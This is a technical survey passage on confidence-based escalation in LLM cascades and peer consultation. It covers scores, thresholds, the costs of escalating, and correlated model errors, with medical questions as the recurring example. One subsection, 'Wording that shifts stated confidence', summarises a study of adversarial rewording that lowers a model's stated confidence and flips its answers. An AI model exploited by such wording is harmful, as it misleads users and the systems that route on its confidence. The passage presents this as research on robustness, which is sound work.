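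The other drawback is cost, because the gate has to draw its samples on every question, including the easy ones. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, worked out when that is worth paying in a cascade. Let one answer from the small model cost 1 and one from the large model cost γ, and let r be the share of questions that the gate escalates. The cascade costs k + rγ per question, and always using the large model costs γ, so the cascade is cheaper only if

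γ > k/(1 − r)

With ten samples and 30% escalation, gating saves money over always using the large model only if the large model costs more than 14 times as much as the small one. The comparison looks worse for peer consultation, where all the models cost about the same. Taking five samples from the primary model costs more than running a full ensemble with no gate, in which the primary model and three peers each answer once.

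In Ding's simulation, a rule that stops sampling once a consensus has formed reduced the average number of samples from 50 to 19.8, with the same error rate.

### Semantic entropy

Agreement only considers the largest group of answers. Entropy also takes account of how the rest are divided:

H = −Σ p_c × log p_c

Here p_c is the share of samples that gave answer c. For B, B, B, C, B, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, so H = −(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2), or about 0.50 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Pishehvar and colleagues divide H by ln k, the value of H when all k answers differ. With k = 5, that gives 0.50/1.61, or 0.31, and low values now mean confidence.

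The extra detail from entropy matters when the majority is small. Splits of 3–2 and 3–1–1 both have an agreement of 0.6, but their normalised entropies are 0.42 and 0.59 because the second split includes three drugs rather than two.

Dividing by log k doesn't make scores comparable between different numbers of samples on multiple-choice questions, although that is its purpose. If 40 of 50 samples are B and 10 are C, the shares are the same as before and H is still 0.50, but log 50 is 3.91, so the score falls to 0.13. With 50 samples and four options, the score can't exceed 0.35. A threshold above 0.35 that was set with five samples would therefore never flag these questions as uncertain.

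Semantic entropy handles free text by grouping replies by meaning before calculating the score. A second, smaller language model checks each pair of replies and groups them only if each implies the other. Five replies might be "hydrochlorothiazide", "HCTZ", "the hydrochlorothiazide he just started", "most likely his new HCTZ" and "doxazosin". A program that compares strings would count five different answers and give a normalised entropy of 1. If the smaller model matches the abbreviation to the full name, the first four replies form one group and the score is again 0.31.

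This two-way test can be too strict. "Hydrochlorothiazide" implies "a thiazide diuretic", but the reverse doesn't hold, so the test counts two compatible answers as a disagreement when one is more precise. This is more likely with long replies, which contain more details that can differ. Pishehvar and colleagues avoid much of the problem by extracting a short final answer from each sample before grouping.

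On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, their version of semantic entropy predicted the small model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.871. It did similarly well on artificial arithmetic problems, but so did a rule that used no model and simply multiplied the number of digits in a problem by the number of operations. On those problems, drawing ten samples per question added nothing beyond an estimate of difficulty that anyone could make by reading the question. On GSM8K, semantic entropy clearly beat the difficulty estimate, even though that estimate used the number of steps in the official solution, which a real system wouldn't have. Few evaluations of gates include a comparison with a difficulty estimate, so some published AUROCs may partly reflect how easy it is to spot a hard question.

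Semantic entropy inherits the main weakness of repeated sampling. Five identical wrong answers have an entropy of zero.

### A trained predictor of correctness

A gate can also learn from past mistakes. The designer collects questions with known answers, records which ones the primary model gets wrong, and trains a small program to predict this. FrugalGPT's scorer, which reads the question and the answer, is of this type. A *probe* instead reads the numbers inside the model while it processes the question. In its simplest form, the probe computes

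P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where h is the list of internal numbers and training sets the weights w and b. In use, this costs next to nothing. Pishehvar and colleagues found that a probe was substantially better than entropy at predicting whether escalation would correct the small model's answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues point to earlier work in which a predictor estimated semantic entropy from the model's internal state, which avoids the repeated samples.

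Trained scorers and probes need labelled data, and they have to be retrained when the provider updates the model or when the questions change. Kolawole, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference*, rebuilt FrugalGPT as a comparison for their own system and needed at least 500 training examples for each model that the scorer had to judge. On harder tasks, the scorer performed poorly and escalated more often than necessary. Probes also need access to the model's internals, which companies don't provide for commercial models.

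Some routers use a simpler method that needs no training. They look up past questions that resemble the new one and use each model's record on them to estimate how well it will do, as Moslem and Kelleher describe. Pishehvar and colleagues tried this and got an AUROC of 0.908 on artificial arithmetic problems but 0.518, barely above chance, on real questions. They had predicted the drop. Arithmetic problems with similar wording in the artificial dataset are also similarly difficult, so past problems indicate how hard a new one will be. This doesn't hold for real questions. Two questions about lithium may share most of their words even though one is routine and every model gets the other wrong.

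### Agreement between different models

All the signals so far come from one model or from its record. Comparing its answers with those of other models can reveal mistakes that it makes every time. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives the example of two models that each repeat a different wrong answer. Each model's own samples agree, so repeated sampling doesn't flag either answer as uncertain, but comparing the two answers shows that at least one is wrong. This doesn't help when the models make the same mistake.

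Kolawole and colleagues built an early version for language models, Agreement-Based Cascading. Each level of the cascade contains several models of similar size, and the score is the share that voted for the winning answer:

vote(x) = (number of models that gave the winning answer)/(number of models)

If the share of models that agree is at or below the threshold, the question moves up a level. In one experiment, three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters voted first. If they disagreed, three models with 27 to 72 billion parameters voted, and if those also disagreed, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion answered. On tests of school mathematics, news headlines, conversational questions and legal reasoning, this cascade cost 2 to 25 times less per request than others, including FrugalGPT and Yue and colleagues' design, at similar accuracy.

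The test saves money only if the voting models are much cheaper than the model they might replace. At 2024 prices, the three small models together cost $0.58 per million tokens and the largest one cost $5, so the test added about 12% to the price of the large-model answer it might make unnecessary. Peer consultation has no such price gap. If the gate queries the peers on every question to see whether they agree, the system has already paid for the consultation that the gate was supposed to avoid.

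*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a way to use a second model with less computation. The second model reads the primary model's answer instead of writing its own, and the system computes how improbable that answer is by the second model's token probabilities. A high value means the second model would probably have written something else. This takes one pass rather than repeated sampling, though again the provider must reveal the probabilities.

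Votes work only when answers match exactly. *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith, 2025) extends the idea to free text. Several small models each write a full reply, and a program measures how similar each reply is to the others. The reply with the highest average similarity is the candidate answer, and that average is the confidence score. If the score is too low, the question goes to Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. The table gives results for cascades limited to 40% of the large model's computation, including the best one that used token probabilities instead of similarity.

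| Task (measure of quality) | Agreement | Token probability | Large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a given text, SQuAD (accuracy) | 0.843 | 0.823 | 0.827 |
| News summaries (overlap with a reference) | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.267 |
| French–English translation (BLEURT score) | 0.747 | 0.744 | 0.747 |
| Trivia without a text, TriviaQA (accuracy) | 0.750 | 0.776 | 0.807 |

Agreement does better on the first three tasks, though only slightly on summaries and translation. On TriviaQA it does worse by 2.6 points. The answers there are typically one to three tokens long, and most of the small models rarely got them right. The models disagreed on nearly every question, so disagreement didn't show which questions the best model had answered correctly. That model's own token probabilities were more informative.

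Short factual answers are common in medicine, so this exception matters for these systems. Long medical answers carry the opposite risk, because a program that measures overall resemblance could rate two paragraphs of advice as very similar when they differ only in the name of the drug. Soiffer and colleagues expect the same problem with computer code, which a tiny difference can break.

### From a score to a decision

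The gate still needs a threshold, τ. The samples B, B, B, C, B have a score of exactly 0.8. If the gate escalates when s(x) < τ, the user gets the answer hydrochlorothiazide when τ is 0.8, but the gate escalates the question when τ is 0.9. With so few samples, how the rule treats ties matters. Kolawole and colleagues' rule also escalates when the score equals the threshold, so it would escalate this question at 0.8. For entropy, the rule is reversed, so the gate escalates a question with a score of 0.31 if the limit is 0.3.

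To choose τ, the designer runs the primary model on questions with known answers that played no part in building the system. For each possible threshold, two numbers matter. *Coverage* is the share of questions that the model answers directly, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers. Here are invented results for 200 questions with five samples each:

| Answer directly if | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
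|---|---|---|---|
| all five samples agree | 120 (60%) | 6 | 5.0% |
| at least four agree | 160 (80%) | 14 | 8.8% |
| at least three agree | 190 (95%) | 29 | 15.3% |
| always | 200 (100%) | 36 | 18.0% |

A hospital that accepts at most 10% errors among direct answers would choose the second row and set τ to 0.8. It should then check the result on fresh questions, because the threshold may have performed well partly by chance. The sample is also small, and by the standard error formula given earlier, 14 errors in 160 answers are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 13%.

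Researchers use different criteria. Bentegeac and colleagues picked the threshold with the largest difference between the share of right answers let through and the share of wrong answers let through. This treats the two kinds of mistake as equally important, which few hospitals would. Kolawole and colleagues call a threshold safe if

P(s(x) ≥ θ and the answer is wrong) ≤ ε

where θ is their threshold and ε is a small tolerance, such as 1% or 5%. This limits wrong direct answers as a share of all questions, which is weaker than it sounds. In the example above, a gate that answered only ten questions directly and got all ten wrong would still meet a 5% limit. Selective risk is the better guide for someone who has to rely on the direct answers.

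They set θ with about 100 held-out examples and found that using more changed it little. A stable estimate can still be too imprecise for a strict limit. If none of 100 test questions produces a wrong direct answer, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Confirming a 1% limit takes about 300 questions with no such errors.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues looked for the threshold that used the least long reasoning while keeping accuracy close to that of reasoning at length about every question. They chose it on one set of questions, applied it to another, and repeated this with different random splits. The gate preserved accuracy while using 25–30% less long reasoning. They also tested a method for questions that arrive one at a time, which sets the threshold at a fixed percentile of all the scores so far. This keeps spending predictable by controlling the number of escalations, but it doesn't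 control the number of errors, because the gate escalates roughly the same share of questions even during a run of unusually hard ones.

A threshold can also fail when the subject changes. In the Charité experiment, the average ECE across the six models was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. A single cut-off for all specialties would let through more errors in the second field than the designer expected. Fixing this requires held-out questions from each field, which take time and expert labour to collect. *Confident or Seek Stronger* (2025), which compared eight uncertainty signals on 14 datasets, proposes a way to build calibration data that carries over to new kinds of questions.

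### Wording that shifts stated confidence

The discussion so far has assumed that nobody is trying to fool the gate. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far adversarial changes in wording can move a model's stated confidence, mainly with Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5. In the worst case, average confidence fell by 30%. The typical effect was smaller, with two of the attacks lowering confidence by about 6 and 8 points on average across both models, three sets of questions and four ways of asking for a rating.

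How the prompt asked for confidence made a large difference. On MedMCQA, one attack lowered GPT-3.5's average confidence only from 94.0 to 93.7 when the prompt asked for just an answer and a rating. When Llama-3-8B had to rate each step of its reasoning, the same attack lowered its average from 58.1 to 44.8. But a stable rating is of little use if it stays near 94 whether or not the answer is right.

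Answers often changed along with the confidence ratings, and in the worst setting the attack changed every answer that had been right. In a gated system, lower confidence mostly causes needless escalation, which costs money and risks changing correct answers. Wording that raised confidence would be more dangerous, because wrong answers would pass the gate, but Obadinma and Zhu designed their attacks only to lower confidence. Most of the usual defences they tried had no effect or made things worse.

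## When does escalating a question raise accuracy, and what does it cost?

Escalating a question can change whether the user gets a right answer in only two ways. It can *repair* an error, when the primary model was wrong and the final answer is right, or *spoil* a correct answer, when the primary model was right and the final answer is wrong. If both answers are right or both are wrong, the extra calls cost money and leave accuracy where it was. So

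change in accuracy = share escalated and repaired − share escalated and spoiled

Both are shares of all questions, including those that the primary model answers directly.

### A thousand questions

Suppose a primary model gets 750 of 1,000 questions right. The gate escalates 250 questions, 110 that the primary model got right and 140 that it got wrong. The peers and the final model fix 45 of the 140 errors and change 20 of the 110 correct answers to wrong ones. The system gets 750 + 45 − 20 = 775 questions right, so accuracy rises from 75% to 77.5%. By Miller's formula for paired results, the standard error of this gain is √65/1000, or about 0.8 percentage points, so the gain is probably not due to chance.

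The system still makes 225 errors. The gate accepted 110 of them without consulting the peers, along with 640 correct answers. Even if the peers corrected all 140 escalated errors and made no new ones, accuracy would reach only 89%.

The result also depends on how many of the escalated answers were right to begin with. The invented system repairs 32% of the escalated errors and spoils 18% of the escalated correct answers. If a is the share of escalated answers that were already right, escalation raises accuracy only when

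repair rate ÷ spoil rate > a ÷ (1 − a)

Here a is 0.44, so the ratio has to exceed 0.79. It is about 1.8, which meets the condition. But in Bentegeac and colleagues' test of GPT-4o, about two thirds of the answers that the best threshold would have escalated were right, so peers would have to repair errors at more than twice the rate at which they spoil correct answers. The condition is usually harder to meet when the primary model is more accurate.

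### How far to raise the threshold

Escalating more questions lifts the 89% ceiling but puts more correct answers at risk. Suppose the gate's score is the agreement among five samples, and the same 1,000 questions divide up like this:

| Agreement | Questions | Right before escalation | Right after escalation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 or less | 100 | 30 | 45 | +15 |
| 0.6 | 150 | 80 | 90 | +10 |
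| 0.8 | 200 | 160 | 156 | −4 |
| 1.0 | 550 | 480 | 470 | −10 |

A threshold of 0.8 escalates the questions in the top two rows, which gives the 775 correct answers. Raising it to 0.9 would add the 200 questions with an agreement of 0.8. The primary model got 40 of those wrong. The final model would correct some of them, but it would also change some right answers to wrong ones, for a net loss of four correct answers. Escalating everything, as an ensemble does, would give 761 correct answers, which is more than the primary model gets alone but fewer than with the gate.

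Bouchard derives the general condition for the best threshold when there are two models:

m₂(τ) − m₁(τ) = λc

Here m₁(τ) and m₂(τ) are the accuracies of the first and second model on questions whose score is exactly τ, c is the cost of escalating one question, and λ is the gain in accuracy that the designer requires per unit of money. A designer who ignores cost sets λ to zero and raises the threshold until the two models are equally accurate on questions at the threshold. In the table, that threshold lies between an agreement of 0.6, where escalation raises accuracy by 6.7 points, and 0.8, where it lowers it by 2. In a longer chain, the ratio of accuracy gained to money spent should be the same at every threshold. Otherwise, the designer could get better accuracy for the same money by escalating more questions where the ratio is high and fewer where it is low.

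### The score has to predict the right errors

A gate is only worth having if it chooses questions better than a lottery would. Bouchard compares the two by ordering the questions by confidence score and escalating the lowest-scoring ones, then escalating the same number at random. The difference in accuracy, averaged over every escalation rate from 0 to 100%, is

average gain over random = Γ(primary answer) − Γ(escalated answer)

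Γ = π(1 − π) × (AUROC − ½)

In each Γ, π is the accuracy of the corresponding answer over all questions, and the AUROC measures how well the primary model's confidence score separates the questions where that answer is right from those where it is wrong. Both terms use the same score, so a gate helps to the extent that its score predicts the primary model's errors better than it predicts errors in the escalated answer.

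The formula holds because the gate escalates the lowest-scoring question at almost every escalation rate and the highest-scoring question at almost none. Averaged over all rates, each question therefore counts in proportion to how low it ranks. Correcting a wrong answer helps most near the bottom of the ranking, and replacing a right answer with a wrong one does the most damage there. The average gain thus depends on how strongly rank is related to correctness for each of the two answers. When each answer is either right or wrong, the covariance between rank and correctness is exactly Γ.

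Suppose the primary answers and the escalated answers are both 75% accurate overall, so that π(1 − π) is 0.1875 for each. If the score has an AUROC of 0.80 for the primary answer and 0.70 for the escalated one, the average gain is 0.1875 × 0.30 − 0.1875 × 0.20, or about 1.9 percentage points. The gain is higher at some intermediate escalation rates, because the two methods must give the same result when they escalate nothing or everything. If the score instead mostly reflects how hard a question is for any model, and its AUROC is 0.80 for both answers, the average gain is zero. The score still predicts the primary model's errors just as well, but the gate escalates questions that the peers also get wrong.

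Bouchard measured both AUROCs in real cascades. These are the results for one score, the inverse of perplexity, with models and thresholds that a search program had picked:

| Benchmark | AUROC, first model | AUROC, escalated answer | Average gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.747 | 0.637 | 2.8 points |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 0.786 | 0.665 | 2.4 points |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0.756 | 0.666 | 1.7 points |
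| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.709 | 0.591 | 0.8 points |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.645 | 0.635 | 0.3 points |

On MATH, the score predicted errors in the escalated answer nearly as well as errors in the first, and using it to choose which questions to escalate barely beat choosing at random. On SimpleQA, the gain was also small despite a wide gap between the two AUROCs, which shows why the formula needs the weights. The weight π(1 − π) is largest at 50% accuracy, so on a benchmark where every model is usually wrong, the more accurate model's term has the larger weight, and that term is normally the one subtracted.

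Bouchard showed this more starkly in a simulation, using artificial scores with an AUROC of 0.90 for the first model's answers, better than any score in the table. When these scores reflected only whether that model was right, the average gain over random escalation was 3.2 to 5.7 points. When they reflected shared difficulty as heavily as possible at the same AUROC, the gain fell to between 2.0 and −1.8 points, and was negative on three of the five benchmarks.

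### What cascades to stronger models gain

These results come from cascades, where the next model is usually better. Bouchard used eight models, from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o. For each of 500 budgets, a program chose the best models and thresholds using half of a benchmark's questions, then tested that choice on the other half. It repeated this for 50 random splits. Averaged over budgets, two-model cascades beat the best single model within budget by 2.1 to 8.2 points, depending on the benchmark and on which of nine scores the gate used.

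This is a large gain, but the comparison is only with single models that the budget allowed. The budgets ranged from the cost of the cheapest model to the cost of the most accurate one. If a cheap model costs $1 per batch of questions, a good one costs $10 and the budget is $6, a buyer limited to one model has to take the cheap one and leave $5 unspent, while a cascade can spend that $5 on escalations. With one typical score, the extra spending by two-model cascades over single models came to 35% to 60% of the budget, depending on the benchmark. Part of the gain therefore comes from buying more of the better model's answers, and random escalation would have captured some of it. The comparison is useful for someone with a fixed budget, but it doesn't show that a cascade makes fewer errors than the best model in the pool.

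Allowing chains of three, four or five models did not improve accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest improvement was 0.43 points. The program often chose longer chains because they did better on the questions used for the search, but most of that advantage disappeared on new questions. Even when Bouchard chose and tested the cascades on the same questions, which favors longer chains, a third model added at most 0.9 points at any budget. A third model improved accuracy by 0.4 to 1.1 points on four of the five benchmarks when the artificial scores reflected only each model's own correctness, but those gains disappeared when the scores included as much shared difficulty as possible.

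Long chains can also lose accuracy, as Chen, Chen and Yen (2026) found on MMLU in *Confidence-Driven Multi-Scale Model Selection for Cost-Efficient Inference*. Their gate kept an answer only if the model gave its chosen letter a probability of at least 0.9 and a trained probe predicted that the model knew the answer.

| Cascade (billions of parameters) | Accuracy | Largest model alone | Computation saved |
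|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8 → 70 | 83.2% | 83.6% | 36% |
| Llama 3 → 8 → 70 | 81.5% | 83.6% | 44% |
| Qwen3 8 → 32 | 80.0% | 79.5% | 33% |
| Qwen3 4 → 32 | 75.0% | 79.5% | 53% |

Each model added to the start of a chain may keep a confident wrong answer instead of escalating the question, and the smallest models seem most prone to this. The Qwen3 cascade from 8 to 32 billion parameters beat the large model alone by only half a point. A significance test on the first Llama cascade found its deficit of 0.35 points compatible with chance (p = 0.40), and Qwen3's half-point gain is hardly stronger evidence of a real difference.

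The savings also depend on how easy the questions are. On the much harder GPQA, the Llama cascade from 8 to 70 billion parameters saved only 4%, because the gate let the smaller model answer just 21 of 448 questions, 14 of which it got right.

The identity also applies to peers, since it holds for any escalated answer, including one that a final model writes after reading several peers' answers. The gains may differ in size from those in cascades, where even random escalation to a much better model raises accuracy. If the peers' combined answer is no more accurate overall than the primary model's, random escalation gains nothing on average, and any improvement has to come from using the score to choose which questions to escalate. A combined answer can be more accurate than any single peer's, as the three-model ensemble's was in Kumaresan's test of ACAR, and then random escalation helps too.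 A designer should compare the accuracy of the combined answer with the primary model's before expecting the gains reported for cascades.

### Checking that a gate does real work

A high AUROC can come from several sources, some of which are useless for gating. Pishehvar and colleagues developed a set of checks after some of their own early results proved misleading.

Researchers use at least three meanings of a "successful" escalation. The score may be judged on how well it predicts that the small model is wrong, that the large model is right, or that the small model is wrong and the large one right. Escalating corrects an error only in the third case. The same scores can look good or mediocre depending on which meaning is used, as the paper's test of semantic entropy on 250 GSM8K questions shows. The test used Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters as the small model and Gemma 3 with 12 billion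 as the large one. The last column gives the difficulty estimate taken from the official solution.

| The score should predict that | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, difficulty estimate |
|---|---|---|
| the small model is wrong | 0.871 | 0.649 |
| the large model is wrong | 0.639 | 0.633 |
| the small model is wrong and the large one right | 0.734 | 0.522 |

A question's difficulty is almost useless for predicting whether escalation will correct a wrong answer. Both models get easy questions right and very hard ones wrong, so escalation corrects errors only on questions in between. A gate that escalates the hardest questions first therefore starts with those that neither model can answer correctly. The same reasoning applies when the second model is a peer.

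At its best setting, the gate escalated 56% of the questions and reached 52.8% accuracy, 9.3 points above random escalation at the same rate. We can reconstruct the counts from the reported percentages. The small model answered 93 of the 250 questions correctly. The gate escalated 140 questions, and the large model corrected 45 wrong answers but got 6 wrong that the small model had right, which leaves 93 + 45 − 6 = 132 correct, or 52.8%. Escalating every question would have corrected 50 answers and lost 22. The gate therefore gained most of the possible corrections, avoided most of the losses, and beat the large model alone, which answered 121 correctly.

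The data can also be used to test Bouchard's identity independently. The small model's accuracy was 37.2% and the large model's was 48.4%, so with AUROCs of 0.871 and 0.639 the formula predicts an average gain over random escalation of 5.2 points. The gains that Pishehvar and colleagues report at different escalation rates average about 5.3 points.

There are two reasons to be careful with the figure of 9.3 points. First, it is the best result from several settings tried on the same 250 questions, so it is somewhat optimistic. Second, the large model's accuracy of 48.4% is oddly low, given that PaLM, an older but much larger model, reached 74.4% on GSM8K in 2022. The experiment capped each answer at 256 tokens, which may have cut off some of the large model's working. If so, the cap caused some of the 22 cases in which the large model would have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one,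 and a gate would prevent fewer such errors in normal use. The AUROC for the small model's errors held up on a second sample of 150 questions, at 0.863, but with the same two models.

The third check compares semantic entropy with a difficulty estimate based on counting digits and operations. Semantic entropy did better on GSM8K, but on the artificial arithmetic problems it scored 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs, while the difficulty estimate scored 0.839 and 0.830. Pishehvar and colleagues had first counted the arithmetic results as a success, but they withdrew that claim after adding the comparison. An earlier pilot had given an AUROC of 0.929, but it used only 15 problems.

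The final check doesn't need a confidence score. *Oracle accuracy* is the accuracy of an imaginary system that picks a correct answer whenever either model has one. The gap between oracle accuracy and the accuracy of always calling the large model is the most that any gate could add. It equals the share of questions that the small model gets right and the large one gets wrong. The gap was 8.8 points on GSM8K but 2.1 on the arithmetic problems, where even a perfect gate would have added very little accuracy. In a small pilot on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things, there were no questions that only the small model got right.

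Escalating questions raised accuracy on PopQA, where the large model got 28% right and the small model 12%. Pishehvar and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that escalation is the wrong remedy there because both models lacked the facts on 72% of the questions. The gate did not add to the gain in accuracy, because the system could do no better than call the large model every time.

For a system with peer models, the corresponding test is to consult them on every question in a trial set. A gate can improve on the full ensemble's accuracy by at most the share of questions that the primary model gets right and the ensemble gets wrong. If that share is close to zero, the only reason to have a gate is to reduce cost.

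### When confidence barely beats a lottery

A good result on GSM8K may not carry over to other tasks. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) compares confidence-based escalation with random escalation on three kinds of task, in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. It pairs a small model (1 to 1.7 billion parameters) with a larger one (3 to 4 billion) from the same family, using the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families. The confidence score is the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely answer letters. The table gives the range across the three families.

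| Task | Gain over random, 25% escalated | Gain over random, 50% escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting texts by topic (SIB-200) | 3.8 to 6.3 points | 2.5 to 5.6 points |
| Questions about a given passage (Belebele) | 1.0 to 3.3 points | 1.4 to 4.7 points |
| Academic knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-ProX-Lite) | 0.1 to 0.7 points | −1.0 to 1.1 points |

On the academic questions, only one of the six gains was clearly different from zero, and with six comparisons, that one could easily be due to chance. Escalation could have repaired more errors. An oracle that escalated half the questions would have reached 33% to 36% accuracy, while the confidence gate reached 20% to 25%. But confidence barely predicted which questions escalation would repair, with an average AUROC of 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. Even on the fifth of questions where they were most confident, the small models were wrong 63% to 86%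 of the time.

Medical licensing exams resemble these academic questions more than they resemble sorting texts by topic, which is a bad sign for gates that route medical questions. However, these models are tiny by current standards, and the larger of them got fewer than 30% of the academic questions right. Answer probabilities did separate GPT-4o's right and wrong answers well in Bentegeac and colleagues' medical test, but that doesn't show whether a peer model would correct the errors.

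The results also show that most of the cascade's gain came from the larger model's higher accuracy. On Belebele, the small Qwen3 model scored 48.7% and the larger one 74.5%. Escalating half the questions by confidence gave 66.3%, a rise of 17.6 points. Random escalation would have produced about 13 of those points, so selecting questions by confidence added fewer than 5. A system whose peers are no better than its primary model would not gain the other 13.

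A single threshold can also escalate some groups of questions much more often than others. When the Qwen3 gate escalated half of all Belebele questions, it escalated 28% of those in English and 59% of those in Hindi. Hossen and colleagues also tried giving every language the same escalation quota. This changed overall accuracy by at most 0.7 points across the nine combinations of task and model family. English gained 1.4 points on average, and each of the other three languages lost about half a point or less. A hospital should therefore check escalation rates and accuracy by specialty as well as overall.

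### Counting calls

Once the designer knows how much accuracy a gate adds, the remaining question is the price. The simplest measure is the number of calls to a model:

calls per question = g + (1 − r)d + r(m + 1)

Here g is the number of calls needed to get the confidence score, r is the share of questions escalated, d is the number of further calls the primary model needs to answer directly, and m is the number of peers. The 1 stands for the final model. In CURE, the primary model rates its confidence in one call and answers directly in a second, so g and d are both 1. There are two peers, so m is 2. With 25% escalation, CURE averages 1 + 0.75 + 0.75, or 2.5 calls per question, compared with 3 for always consulting the two peers and the final model.

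| Design, with two peers | Calls if sure | Calls if unsure | Average at 25% escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE: rating first, then answer | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Answer and rating in one reply | 1 | 4 | 1.75 |
| Five samples from the primary model | 5 | 8 | 5.75 |
| Peers and final model on every question | 3 | 3 | 3 |

CURE's gate saves only a sixth of the calls, and would save none if it escalated half the questions. The separate rating call uses up most of the potential saving. The gate that takes five samples is worth the extra calls only if it protects enough correct answers.

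The comparison with the primary model alone is less favorable. If a CURE-like system achieved the result in the invented example, it would answer 25 more of the 1,000 questions correctly but make 2,500 calls instead of 1,000, which is 60 extra calls for each additional correct answer.

### Why tokens and delay matter more

Some calls cost much more than others. CURE's rating call produces one or two words, while its final call produces 200 to 300 words of reasoning. Providers charge by the token, and often charge more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads. At the May 2026 prices Bouchard used, GPT-4o cost $2.50 per million tokens read and $10 per million written.

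Suppose a question is 300 tokens long, a written token costs four times as much as a token read, and all the models charge the same. A call with a reply of about five tokens then costs 320 units, and a final call that reads 320 tokens and writes 330 costs 1,640. A question on which the primary model is confident takes two short calls and costs 640 units. An escalated question takes three short calls and the final call, for a total of 2,600. At 25% escalation the average is 1,130 units, against 2,280 when the system always consults the peers. The gate saves a sixth of the calls but about half the money, mainly by avoiding long final answers. The saving would be smaller if every model wrote at length, including the primary model on easy questions.

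Repeated sampling can make gating more expensive than always calling the large model. If a large-model answer costs 12 times as much as a small-model answer, as the models' sizes suggest, the gated system in the GSM8K experiment, with ten samples per question, costs 10 + 0.56 × 12, or 16.7 units per question. Always calling the large model costs 12. The "random escalation at equal cost" comparison therefore favors the gate, because random escalation doesn't need the samples. At these prices, the fair comparison is with the large model alone, which the gated system beats by 4.4 points while costing 39% more.

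Pishehvar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different numbers of samples and found that five were enough. The AUROC for detecting the small model's errors was 0.791 with three samples, 0.865 with five and 0.862 with ten. Using five samples and a mix of semantic entropy and token probabilities, the system escalated 40% of questions and reached 50.8% accuracy at a cost of 9.8 units. It was more accurate than the large model alone and cost less.

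Hossen and colleagues measured time and energy on two graphics processors. With 25% of questions escalated, the cascades took 28% to 58% less time than the larger model alone. With 50% escalated, the reduction was 32% for Gemma but only 3% for Qwen3 and 1% for Llama, and the Llama cascade used slightly more energy than its larger model alone. One reason is that questions with low confidence scores tend to be long. At 25% escalation, the questions escalated by Qwen3's confidence score averaged 457 tokens, compared with 415 for a random selection. Two gates with the same escalation rate can therefore use different amounts of time and energy.

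Delay depends on which calls have to wait for others. The peers can work at the same time, so a system that always consults them makes the user wait for one short call and then one long one. CURE adds a rating call first. If a short call takes one second and the final call takes six, the wait without a gate is always seven seconds. With the gate, it is two seconds when the primary model answers directly and eight when the question is escalated. The gate halves the average wait to 3.5 seconds, but the quarter of questions that are escalated take one second longer.

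With half the questions escalated, the Llama cascade's average delay was 204 milliseconds, almost the same as the larger model's 206. But the slowest 5% of the cascade's answers took at least 795 milliseconds, compared with 630 for the larger model alone.

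## Do different models make different mistakes?

A peer can correct an error only on a question that it gets right and the primary model gets wrong. Two models with the same accuracy may have many such questions or none. If both are right on the same 750 of 1,000 questions, consulting the second one corrects no errors. If they fail on different questions, each could in principle correct most of the other's errors.

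Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, derives two identities that make this precise. Let p be the primary model's accuracy and q the peer's. Let r be the share of questions that only the peer gets right, and d the share that only the primary model gets right. Then

d = r + (p − q)

r = q(1 − p)(1 − φ)

The first identity means that a peer 5 points less accurate than the primary model always has 5 points more opportunities to spoil answers than to repair them. In the second, φ is 0 if the two models' errors are independent and 1 if the peer is never right where the primary model is wrong. Ali tested ten open-weight models on 3,000 difficult SuperGPQA questions. Across the 45 pairs, φ ranged from 0.48 to 0.78, so the weaker model in a pair could repair only 22% to 52% as many answers as it could have if the errors were independent.

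In the invented system from the last section, the gate escalates 250 questions, 140 of which the primary model gets wrong. A peer with the same accuracy on those 250 would answer about 62 of the 140 correctly if its mistakes were independent of the primary model's. With Ali's values of φ, it would answer only 14 to 32 correctly. The true figure might be somewhat higher, because Ali measured φ over whole benchmarks, where easy questions that both models get right raise φ.

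### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose three models are each right 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and the majority answer is used. All three are right with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, 8.4 points more often than a single model.

Now suppose that on half the questions the three models are either all right or all wrong, and that on the other half their errors are independent. Voting can't change the accuracy on the first half, so overall accuracy is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 78.4%, or 74.2%. Voting adds half as much accuracy as it did when all errors were independent, although each model is as accurate as before.

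Voting can also reduce accuracy. If three models answer two-option questions independently and each is right 45% of the time, the majority is right with probability 0.45³ + 3 × 0.45² × 0.55, or about 42.5%.

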